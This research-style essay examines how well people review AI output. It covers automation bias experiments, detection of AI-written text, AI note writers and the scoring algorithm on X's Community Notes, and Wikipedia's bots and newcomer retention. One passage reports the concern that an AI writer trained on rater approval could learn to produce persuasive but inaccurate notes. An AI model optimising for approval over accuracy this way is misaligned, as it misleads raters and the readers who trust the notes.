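People also reject correct advice from machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. One group switched to follow wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, but both were significantly more likely to reject correct advice. The experiment could not detect errors of omission because everyone received advice before they could revise their answer.

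*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment for volunteer review. The researchers paid 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each of the ten screens showed a table and a value "according to the AI", and participants marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted the errors by hand, modelling them on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. They scored the last seven screens, four of which contained an error.

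How many errors people caught depended mainly on the kind of error:

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules on what counts as a valid figure | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so participants could have looked them up. On another table, the AI's value was right, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Recognising that it was right required knowing that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The same lack of knowledge thus led people to reject correct values as well as accept wrong ones. But with only ten tables, each percentage depends on very few items.

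Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to reject a value. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer values as wrong than the other participants did. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so the two groups' overall accuracy was similar (68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model). A community that requires moderators to write a reason for every removal should probably expect fewer removals, both justified and unjustified.

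About 1,200 participants had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, and those with more favourable views of it accepted more of the wrong values. More sceptical participants rejected more correct values but were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, so making people more sceptical would not necessarily improve their work.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, and neither did making the AI's first three values all right or all wrong. The bonus was small and hard to win, so the result is weak evidence about stronger incentives. The task had only ten screens, so it could not test what happens after an hour of checking.

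### Recognising AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether each of 60 articles was written by a person or by AI. GPT-4o had written half of them. The four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing recognised 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. The five who often used them for writing recognised 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only about 4% of the human ones. Both groups were confident, with average ratings of 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 respectively.

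In a forum where 100 of 1,000 answers came from AI, readers like the first four would correctly flag 57 of the AI answers and wrongly flag about 470 of the human ones. Readers like the other five would correctly flag 93 and wrongly flag 36.

The five frequent users then read another 240 articles, including ones by newer models and ones that a model had rewritten to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of all 300 articles. Individuals were less dependable. One reader, who looked too much for signs of informality, recognised only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, a model that OpenAI released during the study, and none of the 30 that o1-pro had written with instructions to sound human. Voting also takes more time. Judging by the pay rates, each reading probably took four to eight minutes, including writing an explanation, so five people would need 20 to 40 minutes of combined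 work to judge one article.

In larger groups, ordinary readers are bad at recognizing AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious Amazon reviewers, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written personal profiles 50 to 52% of the time. It also cites earlier research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only 2 of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above chance.

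That count understates people's ability, because Ramos used the number of readers as the sample size. Two readers of university applications who were right 97% and 99% of the time therefore do not count as clearly better than chance. Knowing what to look for also seems to help. In one small study in the review, people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people without the warning.

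Few tests so far have used more recent models. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one student identified as AI-written 54 of 60 research-article introductions that Claude had written, including all 30 in which it followed a standard template for academic arguments. But the result comes from a single reader, and someone who suspected every text would have identified all 60.

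Software has meanwhile become very good at detecting AI-written text. In a November 2026 preprint, *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked language models to classify 36,427 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. Models did less well when AI had rewritten or polished a person's text. The best model was right 81% of the time on these in a smaller sample.

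Moderators who use such a model would have to guard against automation bias, because the model gives plausible reasons even when it is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as proof that the text was older than language models. When it did so for texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

### Finding factual errors is a different skill

The frequent users in the study by Russell and colleagues looked for words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic sentences and vague, optimistic endings. These signs don't show whether a claim is true, so a moderator who uses chatbots every day may recognise their style at once but not notice that a cited book covers the wrong century. A historian may notice that error but wrongly suspect a careful human writer of using AI, as the study's inexperienced readers did when they took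 a neutral tone as a sign of AI.

Communities therefore need to decide whether they want reviewers to recognise AI output or to check its accuracy. Raters on X already know from the label that a note came from AI, so recognising its style doesn't help them. They need to know whether the source supports the correction. The experiment by Beck and colleagues is closer to that task. Its participants also knew that the value was supposed to come from AI, but they still missed most of the errors that could only be spotted by understanding the rules.

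### How far the results apply to volunteers

The gap in skill should also appear among volunteers, because it doesn't depend on who sets the pace or pays for the work. The cues for recognising AI text are less likely to keep working, as one reader's failure on text from o1-pro shows.

The prevalence effect may well also appear outside the laboratory. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that trained radiologists show the effect even though a medical image, like a pull request, stays in view until the reader moves on. Volunteers may be less prone to it if they enjoy the work, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that intrinsic motivation helps. They may also be less prone to it if they pick out suspicious-looking items instead of taking items from the queue in order, because bad items are then more common in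 what they review.

The vigilance decrement may not apply to most volunteer review. In typical vigilance experiments, the signal appears briefly and the experimenter controls the pace. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. Volunteers can also take the kind of break that helped Mackworth's participants. But volunteers who watch a live feed of edits, where new items push old ones off the screen, work in conditions more like those in Mackworth's experiments.

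The size of the decline also depends on a person's state. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, some researchers attribute much of the decline to motivation and effort. Motivation could therefore protect volunteers who care about their community, though perhaps not those who have stopped caring. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists stress among the influences, so abuse from users might make the decline larger, but the experiments here did not include any hostile users.

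Automation bias is the hardest of these effects to predict. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and other studies of that kind found only weak effects. Many of the studies with stronger effects used paid online workers who had no stake in the answers. This pattern conflicts with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that experts are susceptible too, but it suggests that a maintainer who has to keep working with the code will check it more carefully than a crowdworker would. That maintainer may be more trusting of AI advice about an unfamiliar part of the project. The effect of extra effort seems more likely to persist among volunteers, because people who work unpaid have good reason to save time.

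Laboratory experiments provide little evidence about effects that develop over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it, and that people who are repeatedly asked for approval learn to stop reading. This is a position paper that draws on other research. Testing its claim, or studying burnout, would require following the same reviewers for much longer than one session.

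## Rating records from Community Notes on X

X publishes the notes and ratings from Community Notes under pseudonyms, so researchers can follow the same volunteers for years. By March 2026 about 1.4 million accounts had enrolled. The records show how volunteers rated each note but not whether the raters were right, because nobody planted errors in the notes.

### From proposal to decision

People can propose a note on any post they come across. AI programs, which X first admitted in September 2025, choose from lists of posts that users have flagged. The programs must also pass an admission test and stay within a daily quota.

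Contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They can also tick reasons, such as good sources or a note that the post didn't need. AI programs cannot rate. An algorithm with public code combines the ratings and gives the note one of three statuses:

- *Currently Rated Helpful*: X shows the note to everyone, below the post.
- *Currently Rated Not Helpful*: the raters have rejected the note.
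- *Needs More Ratings*: the raters have not reached agreement, because too few of them have rated the note or because they disagree about it.

The first status requires the ten ratings mentioned earlier, and the second requires about five, according to Miller and colleagues. Either status can change as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X had shown later disappeared, and that this happened more often on posts about politics or health.

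In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed this division of labour, in which people and AI may both write notes but only people decide which ones X shows. They argued that people trust the system because of who judges the notes, regardless of who drafts them. They also warned that AI could produce more notes than raters can handle, that human writers might lose interest, and that an AI trained to please raters might learn to write notes that are persuasive but not accurate.

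### How the algorithm finds agreement

If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. The algorithm instead tries to predict every rating from a few properties of the rater and the note. Li and colleagues give its core equation:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here r is the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful. The term μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more generous than average this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u, and f_n measures how strongly the note appeals to that viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score is i_n, and X shows the note if this score is above about 0.4. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, without any data on raters' politics, and these viewpoints largely match the divide between left and right.

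Suppose μ is 0.4 and the raters form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, all of average generosity. Thirty raters from the first camp mark a note as helpful, and ten from the second mark it as not helpful. The equation fits these ratings exactly if f_n is 0.5 and i_n is 0.1, because 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. Three-quarters of the raters liked the note, but its score, i_n, is only 0.1, so X doesn't show it. If 90% of each camp had liked it, viewpoint would explain none of the variation in ratings, the score would be 0.5, and X would show the note.

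The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero. Li and Bakker explain that this affects notes with few ratings most, so a note that ten people like can score lower than an equally popular note with a hundred ratings. A note that gets little attention is therefore at a disadvantage even after it passes the minimum.

### Three evaluations of AI writers

Three evaluations compare AI notes with other notes, and they don't rank them in the same way.

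| | Li and Bakker | R Street Institute | Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2025 to January 2026 | September 2025 to March 2026 | 2 to 29 June 2026 |
| AI notes | 1,614 from their own writer | 31,464 from 24 accounts | 41% of all proposed notes, from the Community Notes team's own writer |
| Comparison | 1,332 human notes on the same posts | All 392,451 human notes | All other notes, by people and AI |
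| Notes shown | 13.07% of AI notes, 18.02% of human notes | 18.0% of AI notes, 8.9% of human notes | The writer produced 52% of all shown notes |
| Ratings used | Median of 22 per AI note, 51 per human note | 304 per shown AI note, 908 per shown human note | The writer's notes took 22% of all ratings |

All three teams have some interest in the result. Li and Bakker built the writer they tested, Miller and colleagues run both the system and the writer, and the R Street team uses its findings to argue against regulation. But the data are public, and the teams disagree mostly because they compared different things.

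Timing explains much of the poor result in the earliest evaluation. The AI writer received a post only after enough users had flagged it. Of its 1,597 posts, 814 also had a human note, and on those posts 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, which helps their scores. Li and Bakker found that among notes with at least 30 ratings, X had shown 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the shares were 21.6% and 22.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second comparison included only 190 AI notes. The first comparison is also imperfect, because notes that people like may attract more ratings.

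Individual ratings favoured the AI notes. Politically neutral raters marked them as helpful about 90% of the time, compared with 77% for human notes, and left-leaning and right-leaning raters also preferred them, by smaller margins. The gap was smaller when the same person rated both kinds of note on the same post. The two notes got equal ratings in 71% of these comparisons, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. The AI writer seems to have been about as good as the people who chose to write on the same posts, and perhaps slightly better.

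The R Street result depends heavily on which posts people and AI programs write about. AI programs work from posts that users have already flagged, where a note is more likely to succeed, while people also write about obscure posts and cryptocurrency spam. On the posts that Li and Bakker's writer chose, human notes had a success rate of 18.02%. That is about twice the 8.9% that the R Street Institute found for human notes in general, and the same as its figure for AI notes. Much of AI's apparent advantage could therefore come from the choice of posts.

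About 17.6% of the human notes in the R Street data argued that the post was *not* misleading, an option AI programs don't have. If X showed none of those notes, it showed about 10.9% of the remaining human notes, which narrows the gap a little.

The figures of 304 and 908 ratings per shown note inherit this problem. Each is the average number of ratings per note divided by the share of notes that X shows:

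- AI notes: 54.8 / 0.180 ≈ 304
- human notes: 81.3 / 0.0895 ≈ 908

The threefold difference arises because AI notes succeed twice as often and receive about a third fewer ratings each. They may receive fewer ratings because fewer people see them, rather than because they are easier to judge.

By June 2026, AI programs could get some posts within minutes. When the Community Notes team's AI writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the AI note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes that the AI writer deleted. This reverses the timing handicap that Li and Bakker's writer had. The team's writer also avoids posts that are unlikely to get a shown note, and deletes its own notes if early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three. It produced 52% of shown notes with 22% of ratings, which is about 3.8 times as many shown notes per rating as everyone else. This saves volunteers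 work, but the figure reflects the whole system of choosing posts, writing notes and deleting them, so it is weak evidence of how good the prose or the research is.

The share of posts that get a note shown also varies by period. The team's writer got a note shown on 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts it wrote about, depending on the list a post came from. That is roughly half the rate the R Street Institute found for AI notes through March. The writer was taking on posts that fewer users had flagged, and many more AI notes were competing for ratings by then. The figures Miller and colleagues report can't separate these two explanations for the lower rate.

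### Are raters the bottleneck?

Most notes never get a final status. In the R Street data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for more ratings. One possible reason is that the volunteers can't keep up.

The notes in the R Street study received about 33.6 million ratings in total, or 79 per note, nearly eight times the minimum needed for a note to be shown. At the study's assumed 1.5 minutes per rating, that is about 840,000 hours of volunteer work in seven months. But the ratings are very unevenly spread. A note on a famous politician's post may get hundreds of ratings while one on an obscure post gets four. Even among the notes that Li and Bakker studied, all on posts that users had flagged, 30% of the AI notes and 14% of the human notes had fewer than ten ratings.

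In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. Miller and colleagues write that counts can be low because few people see some posts and because contributors can skip notes they don't find helpful. If raters often skip bad notes, a low count is partly a sign that they found the note unhelpful. That possibility weakens the R Street Institute's estimate that 6,193 of 7,040 neglected AI notes would be shown if raters got to them. The estimate assumes that unrated notes are as good as the same writer's other notes.

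The remaining undecided notes have enough ratings but not enough agreement. Of 22,499 undecided AI notes in the R Street data, 7,040 (31%) had too few ratings, and a filter had blocked the others because their early ratings split along political lines. This 31% is not comparable with the 54%, because the 54% also covers human notes. The two studies could also classify the same note differently. If a note had seven ratings, all from one political side, one study could count it as having too few ratings and the other as blocked.

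It isn't clear whether more ratings could unblock the blocked notes. The R Street study first says that more raters from the other camp could still do so, but later says that additional ratings could not. More volunteers probably won't help if the other camp has already looked at a note and disliked it. But if only one camp has looked at it, the community is short of reviewers with the other viewpoint after all, much as a team with time to spare can be short of people who can judge medical claims.

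Some undecided notes once had a verdict and lost it. The R Street study counts 7,423 AI notes that had ever received a verdict, but only 6,391 that still had one when the data was collected, which suggests that about 14% went back to being undecided. The same calculation gives 21% for human notes. These notes lost their verdicts after further ratings, so they aren't simply a backlog of notes that raters haven't reached.

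The median time to a verdict fell from about 7.5 hours to about 5 over the seven months, while AI output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. This is only weak evidence that AI notes were not overloading the raters, because the median leaves out undecided notes and AI programs still wrote only 10.5% of notes in February.

The best evidence against a fixed limit is that X showed 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived, according to Miller and colleagues, so raters are approving far more notes than they used to. Perhaps they are doing more work, or the notes reach them sooner and need less argument. It is hard to tell without a count of active raters for the two periods.

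AI notes waste some of this effort. In the R Street data, raters marked AI notes as not needed 277,282 times, which at 1.5 minutes each is about 6,900 hours. Some of those notes corrected jokes. Even if the facts in such a note are correct, the volunteer still has to read the post, understand the joke and reject the note. Li and Bakker found the same weakness in their own AI writer. On posts with both kinds of note, raters gave this reason in 36.6% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes.

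### Fewer writers, and an unknown number of raters

People were losing interest in writing notes before any AI program could write one. Indicator reported in 2025 that between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month of 2024, and that the number mostly fell the following year. It later put the fall at 8.4%. However, the average number of people writing in Japanese rose by 8% in 2025.

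New writers also leave sooner. Of those who started in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Most of the decline happened before September 2025, so competition from AI writers can't be the original cause.

One possible cause is disappointment, because the share of notes that X showed fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The analysis behind the Indicator figures tested this by comparing people whose first note scored just above the threshold for being shown with those whose first note scored just below it. These notes were probably of similar quality, but only some were shown. Having a first note shown made people 5% more likely to write another.

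That is good evidence that recognition matters, but the effect is far too small to explain the decline. If five fewer newcomers in every hundred have their first note shown, an effect of this size would reduce the number who write again by about a quarter of 1%. Having several notes go unshown might discourage writers more than having one, but the comparison didn't test this.

The trend since AI writers arrived is less clear. Between September 2025 and February 2026, people wrote about 60,000 to 70,000 notes a month with no sign of a decline, and the R Street Institute concluded that AI was adding to human notes without displacing them. AI output then grew much further, and Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

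The June figures suggest that people had started to write fewer notes. The Community Notes team's AI writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in 28 days. If that was 41% of all notes, everyone else wrote about 58,000, and some of those came from other AI programs. In the 28 days of February, people alone wrote 69,401. This calculation is rough, and June may have been quiet for other reasons.

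The number of human-written notes shown to the public also seems to have fallen slightly. If the team's writer still produced 52% of shown notes in September 2026, the 86% growth means that all other writers together had about 89 notes shown for every 100 a year earlier. Miller and colleagues nonetheless describe AI writing as additive, because total coverage has grown. On 42% of the posts with a shown note, only an AI program had proposed one, and they infer that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write their own. That may be right, and if so, people could get out of the habit of writing notes.

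*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the preprint behind the Indicator article, lists AI writers and X users' growing habit of asking the chatbot Grok to check facts among the threats that are hard to quantify. A user who gets an instant answer from Grok may see less reason to write a note or wait for one. Grok, AI writers and changes to the program all affect the same people at the same time, so the overall trend doesn't show how much each matters.

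All of these figures are counts of writers. A shortage of raters would matter more for review quality, and someone who stops writing notes may well keep rating them. Researchers could use the public data to count active raters each month. They could also test for fatigue by comparing how the same person rates notes early and late in an evening, since each rating has a pseudonym and a time. None of the three evaluations ran this test, so they provide no evidence that individual raters became less careful as the number of AI notes grew.

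### Agreement is not accuracy

Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on the site shows that people value them. The ratings support that claim, but they can't establish that the notes are true, because raters who agree that a note is helpful may all have missed the same invented date.

The algorithm may also keep an accurate note hidden if it embarrasses one political camp. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that the algorithm is highly sensitive to raters' tendency to mark down notes that conflict with their politics. A note wrongly kept hidden this way looks like one whose review is unfinished.

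None of the three evaluations had experts check a sample of AI notes for accuracy. The closest substitute is the reason raters tick when they dislike a note. Li and Bakker found that, on posts with both AI and human notes, raters marked the note incorrect in 24.0% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes and 22.6% of those of human notes, which is not a significant difference. In the R Street data, the shares were 31.9% and 31.6%. Raters therefore reported errors about equally often for both kinds of note, but their ability to spot errors is in doubt.

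AI notes appear to cite slightly better sources. Li and Bakker checked the cited websites against ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news sites. On a scale from 0 to 5, AI notes averaged 3.48 and human notes 3.21. However, only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes led to a graded site. Human notes also cited posts on X more often, and these can be the best evidence of what someone said. A reputable site may also fail to support the sentence that cites it, which the site's grade would not show.

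Miller and colleagues cite research from 2024 that examined human-written notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. This is encouraging about the raters, but the research covers one topic with plenty of published evidence, and it predates AI writers. AI notes may go wrong on other topics. The R Street Institute noticed that AI writers accuse posts of containing manipulated media three times as often as people do, and took this as a sign that AI is good at detecting it. However, making more accusations doesn't show that they are correct. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and said that it lacked the specialised tools to recognise such material.

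Li and colleagues' 2025 warning that notes could persuade raters without being accurate has also become more relevant. The Community Notes team now trains one of its writing models on what people previously found helpful, and uses other models to predict which drafts will succeed. Raters favor clear sources and neutral language, which usually accompany accuracy. But these features are weaker evidence of careful research when a model has learned to produce them directly. A rater who once relied on a note's tone or the presence of a Reuters link would now have to open the link.

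## Edit records from Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps almost every version of every article, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Researchers can see how long a bad edit stayed up, who removed it, and whether its author edited again. Because the records go back to 2001, they also show effects that take years to appear.

### How Wikipedia checks edits and new pages

A change to an existing article goes through automatic checks first. Edit filters compare it with known patterns of abuse and can block it before anyone sees it. Bots check it again within seconds of publication. ClueBot NG, the most active of these on the English Wikipedia, uses machine learning to recognise vandalism and reverts (undoes) it without human approval. By 2012 it was reverting more than 40,000 edits a month, with a median delay of 5 seconds, according to *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration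 System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012).

The Wikipedia bot ClueBot NG has to be cautious because no person approves its decisions. Its description page, *User:ClueBot NG*, gives a setting at which it wrongly reverts one good edit in a thousand and catches about 40% of vandalism, leaving the rest to people.

Volunteers known as patrollers look for damaging edits in a feed of recent changes. Many use Huggle, a program that queues suspicious edits and lets the patroller approve or revert each one with a click, or Twinkle, which adds similar buttons to Wikipedia's own pages. Editors who follow an article or happen to read it may catch what the patrollers miss.

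New articles get a more thorough check. Experienced volunteers called new-page reviewers look at the sources and decide whether the subject merits an article. The article is usually live in the meantime, though search engines don't normally list it yet. People with very new accounts must instead submit a draft, which stays out of the encyclopedia until a volunteer accepts it. This rule began as a trial. When there are too few reviewers, readers see more unchecked articles and people who submit drafts wait longer.

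### When ClueBot NG went down

The anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated the outages as natural experiments. The outages were presumably unrelated to how many vandals were active, so any change in how quickly bad edits were removed was probably due to the bot's absence.

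The overall time to revert an edit almost doubled. A smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted at first, but editors caught up later. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that other parts of the system had taken over the bot's work but did it far more slowly.

This doesn't necessarily mean that individual patrollers slowed down. Suppose the bot removes 40 of every 100 bad edits almost instantly and people remove the other 60 after an average of 10 minutes. The overall average is then 6 minutes. Without the bot, people have to remove all 100, so the average rises to 10 minutes even if they work as quickly as before. If the longer queue raises their average to 12 minutes, the overall average doubles, but 4 of the 6 added minutes come from losing the bot and only 2 from the queue.

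In 2011, then, volunteers could do the bot's work. If the bot normally caught 40% of vandalism, its absence raised everyone else's load by two-thirds, and the volunteers found the time. But reframetech, a German project on the social effects of algorithms, points out that Wikipedians would rather have spent that time writing articles.

It is less clear how long the volunteers could have kept going. People who volunteer their evenings during a two-week emergency may not do so for a year. Vandalism is also quick to judge, since an insult in the middle of a biography takes seconds to spot. A team that can revert an extra 1,300 acts of vandalism a day, roughly the number the bot handled in 2012, could not check as many plausible articles with twenty citations each.

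### How quality control drove away newcomers

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell for years. Halfaker and colleagues suspected that the review system was part of the cause. Patrollers had responded to Wikipedia's enormous growth between 2004 and 2007 with stricter standards and faster tools.

One alternative explanation was that newcomers had got worse and their edits deserved to be rejected. To test this, the researchers and a group of Wikipedians classified about 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 by their first edits, without seeing the dates. The share who were at least trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level. The number of active editors began to decline a year after that fall, so worse newcomers are unlikely to explain the decline.

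Wikipedia began reverting well-meaning newcomers more often, and fewer of them stayed. In the first half of 2006, 6.1% had an edit reverted in their first session, and 25.6% were still editing at least two months later. In the first half of 2007, the figures were 18.2% and 11.7%. Each percentage is based on only about 80 people, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the share who stayed did not recover in later years.

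The rise in reverts can't account for the whole decline. If every newcomer whose edit was reverted had left immediately, and the others had stayed at the same rate in both years, the share who stayed would have fallen from 25.6% to 22.3%, about a quarter of the actual drop. Deleted articles and impersonal warnings may explain some of the rest. In the study's statistical model, newcomers also became less likely to stay as the years went by, whether or not anyone had rejected their work. Halfaker and colleagues claim only that Wikipedia's reaction to its growth caused the decline "at least in part", and the figures support that.

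The tools for reverting edits seem to have made rejection worse. By 2010, they accounted for 40% of the reverts of well-meaning newcomers' edits, up from none in 2006. By Wikipedia custom, someone whose edit was reverted can raise it on the article's discussion page, and the person who reverted it should answer there. In 2010, editors who reverted by hand answered 56% of the time. Over the whole study period, Twinkle users answered 53% of the time and Huggle users 7%. Hundreds of newcomers tried to discuss a revert with a bot, but none of the major bots could reply.

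The study offers weaker evidence than its reputation suggests that reverts made with tools drive away more good newcomers than ordinary reverts do. Well-meaning newcomers who were reverted had about 40% lower odds of staying. The odds were lower still when the revert was made with a tool, but that estimate is very imprecise, and the extra reduction could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. In a sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, the extra reduction was about half and the estimate was much more precise, but that sample includes vandals, whose departure does Wikipedia no harm.

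In *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (2018), TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated the parts of the analysis they could on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia and got the same results, so the problem is not unique to Wikipedia.

### Fewer newcomers, then fewer reviewers

Patrollers start out as newcomers, so a review system that drives newcomers away will later have fewer patrollers. Suppose 1,000 well-meaning people join each month, one in twenty of those who stay later becomes a patroller, and patrollers remain active for three years on average. If 25.6% of newcomers stay, the community gains about 13 patrollers a month and eventually has about 460. If 11.7% stay, it gains about 6 a month and eventually has about 210.

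Rejecting edits faster shrinks the queue within days, but the resulting shortage of patrollers takes years to appear because the existing ones carry on in the meantime. By then, few people will connect the shortage to the faster rejections. This loop is slower and harder to notice than the one in which overworked volunteers quit and leave more work for everyone else.

Wikipedia's editor numbers stopped falling, but the editors now look after far more material. In *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), which Techdirt republished in July, the researcher Ryan McGrady writes that the English Wikipedia has had about 40,000 contributors since 2010. The encyclopedia had 1 million articles in 2006 and passed 7 million in May 2025.

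The number of administrators has kept falling, from almost 1,800 in 2011 to slightly more than 800, and some of those are inactive. Administrators are volunteers elected by the community who can delete articles and block people from editing. Most patrolling doesn't require these powers, so total review capacity has probably fallen by less. But these powers are often needed to finish dealing with a bad article or a persistent vandal. *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, published by 404 Media, reports that Wikipedia decided to let administrators delete some AI-generated articles quickly. This gave the remaining administrators extra work.

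McGrady analysed two decades of Wikipedia's moderation records and concluded that volunteers have come to put article quality first in ways that weaken the project's ability to recruit and keep new people. This fits what Halfaker and colleagues found, and it comes at a time when good recruits matter even more. However, the number of blocks is an ambiguous measure of strain, because it can rise when abuse increases, when administrators become stricter, or when one persistent person keeps opening new accounts.

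### Flags change whose edits patrollers revert

Patrollers can't examine every edit, so they use shortcuts. Newcomers and people without accounts are more likely to cause damage, and a Wikipedia manual advises people who fight vandalism to consider who made an edit. As a result, patrollers can end up scrutinizing harmless edits by newcomers while missing careless ones by editors they recognize.

In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) tested whether software changes this, using 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning system scored how likely each edit was to be damaging, and the feed of recent changes flagged edits that scored above a threshold. As in the comparison of first-time writers on Community Notes, the researchers compared edits just above and just below the threshold. These edits had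 nearly the same scores, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is probably due to the flag.

Patrollers reverted flagged edits more often, and the increase was largest for edits by established editors, perhaps because patrollers were already examining newcomers closely and the flag drew their attention to people they would otherwise have trusted. Other editors were less likely to undo a revert if the original edit had been flagged.

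TeBlunthuis and colleagues take this as a sign that flags can make moderation fairer. Flags that led patrollers to real damage would reduce reversals, but so would automation bias, if other editors trusted the flags or were reluctant to defend an edit that software had marked as suspicious. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to judge a sample of the edits without seeing the flags.

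Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu later replicated much of the study and found that the effect may also vary between Wikipedia editions, TeBlunthuis and colleagues noted in a blog post.

### How much AI text reaches Wikipedia

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gives an early estimate of how many new articles contain AI-generated text. Two AI detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, flagged more than 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of German, French and Italian ones. The flagged articles were often self-promotional or one-sided.

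Brooks and colleagues present their figures as lower bounds because detectors miss some AI text, but detectors also flag some human-written articles, so the true share could be lower than the flagged share. If a detector flags 5% of new articles, including 1% of the human-written ones, the true share of AI articles is 4.0% if it catches all of them, 5.1% if it catches 80%, and 8.2% if it catches half.

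The share was much higher by late 2025, when about 20% of new articles and drafts were AI-generated, IEEE Spectrum reported in autumn 2026. It put the share at 15 to 16% in early 2026. These figures include drafts, many of which never become articles, so part of the increase since 2024 may come from counting different pages.

The fall in early 2026 is also hard to interpret. Stricter rules, which now include a 2026 guideline on language models, may have led people to submit less AI text or to disguise it. A detector that worked well on last year's models may also miss more text from this year's. Even if the share did fall, the number of AI pages could have risen if total submissions grew.

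*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all of these, because it estimates the impact of language models at about 1% in certain categories of article. But the estimate covers Wikipedia's articles in general, most of which are older than ChatGPT. New pages, where the reviewers work, can contain a lot of AI text long before it makes up much of the encyclopedia.

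Patrollers who rely on their own judgement face a similar problem with false alarms. A guide by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and fix AI text, says that even heavy users of language models are right about whether text is AI-generated only about 90% of the time. If 20 of 100 new pages are AI-generated, almost a third of the tags added by a patroller with that accuracy would be mistakes.

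### Real sources that don't support the text

The burden on reviewers depends on the share of pages written by AI, but also on what is wrong with those pages and how long it takes to find out. The best evidence on these last two points comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit whose programmes, mostly for students, bring in about 19% of new active editors on the English Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how it ran the 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking those articles by hand.

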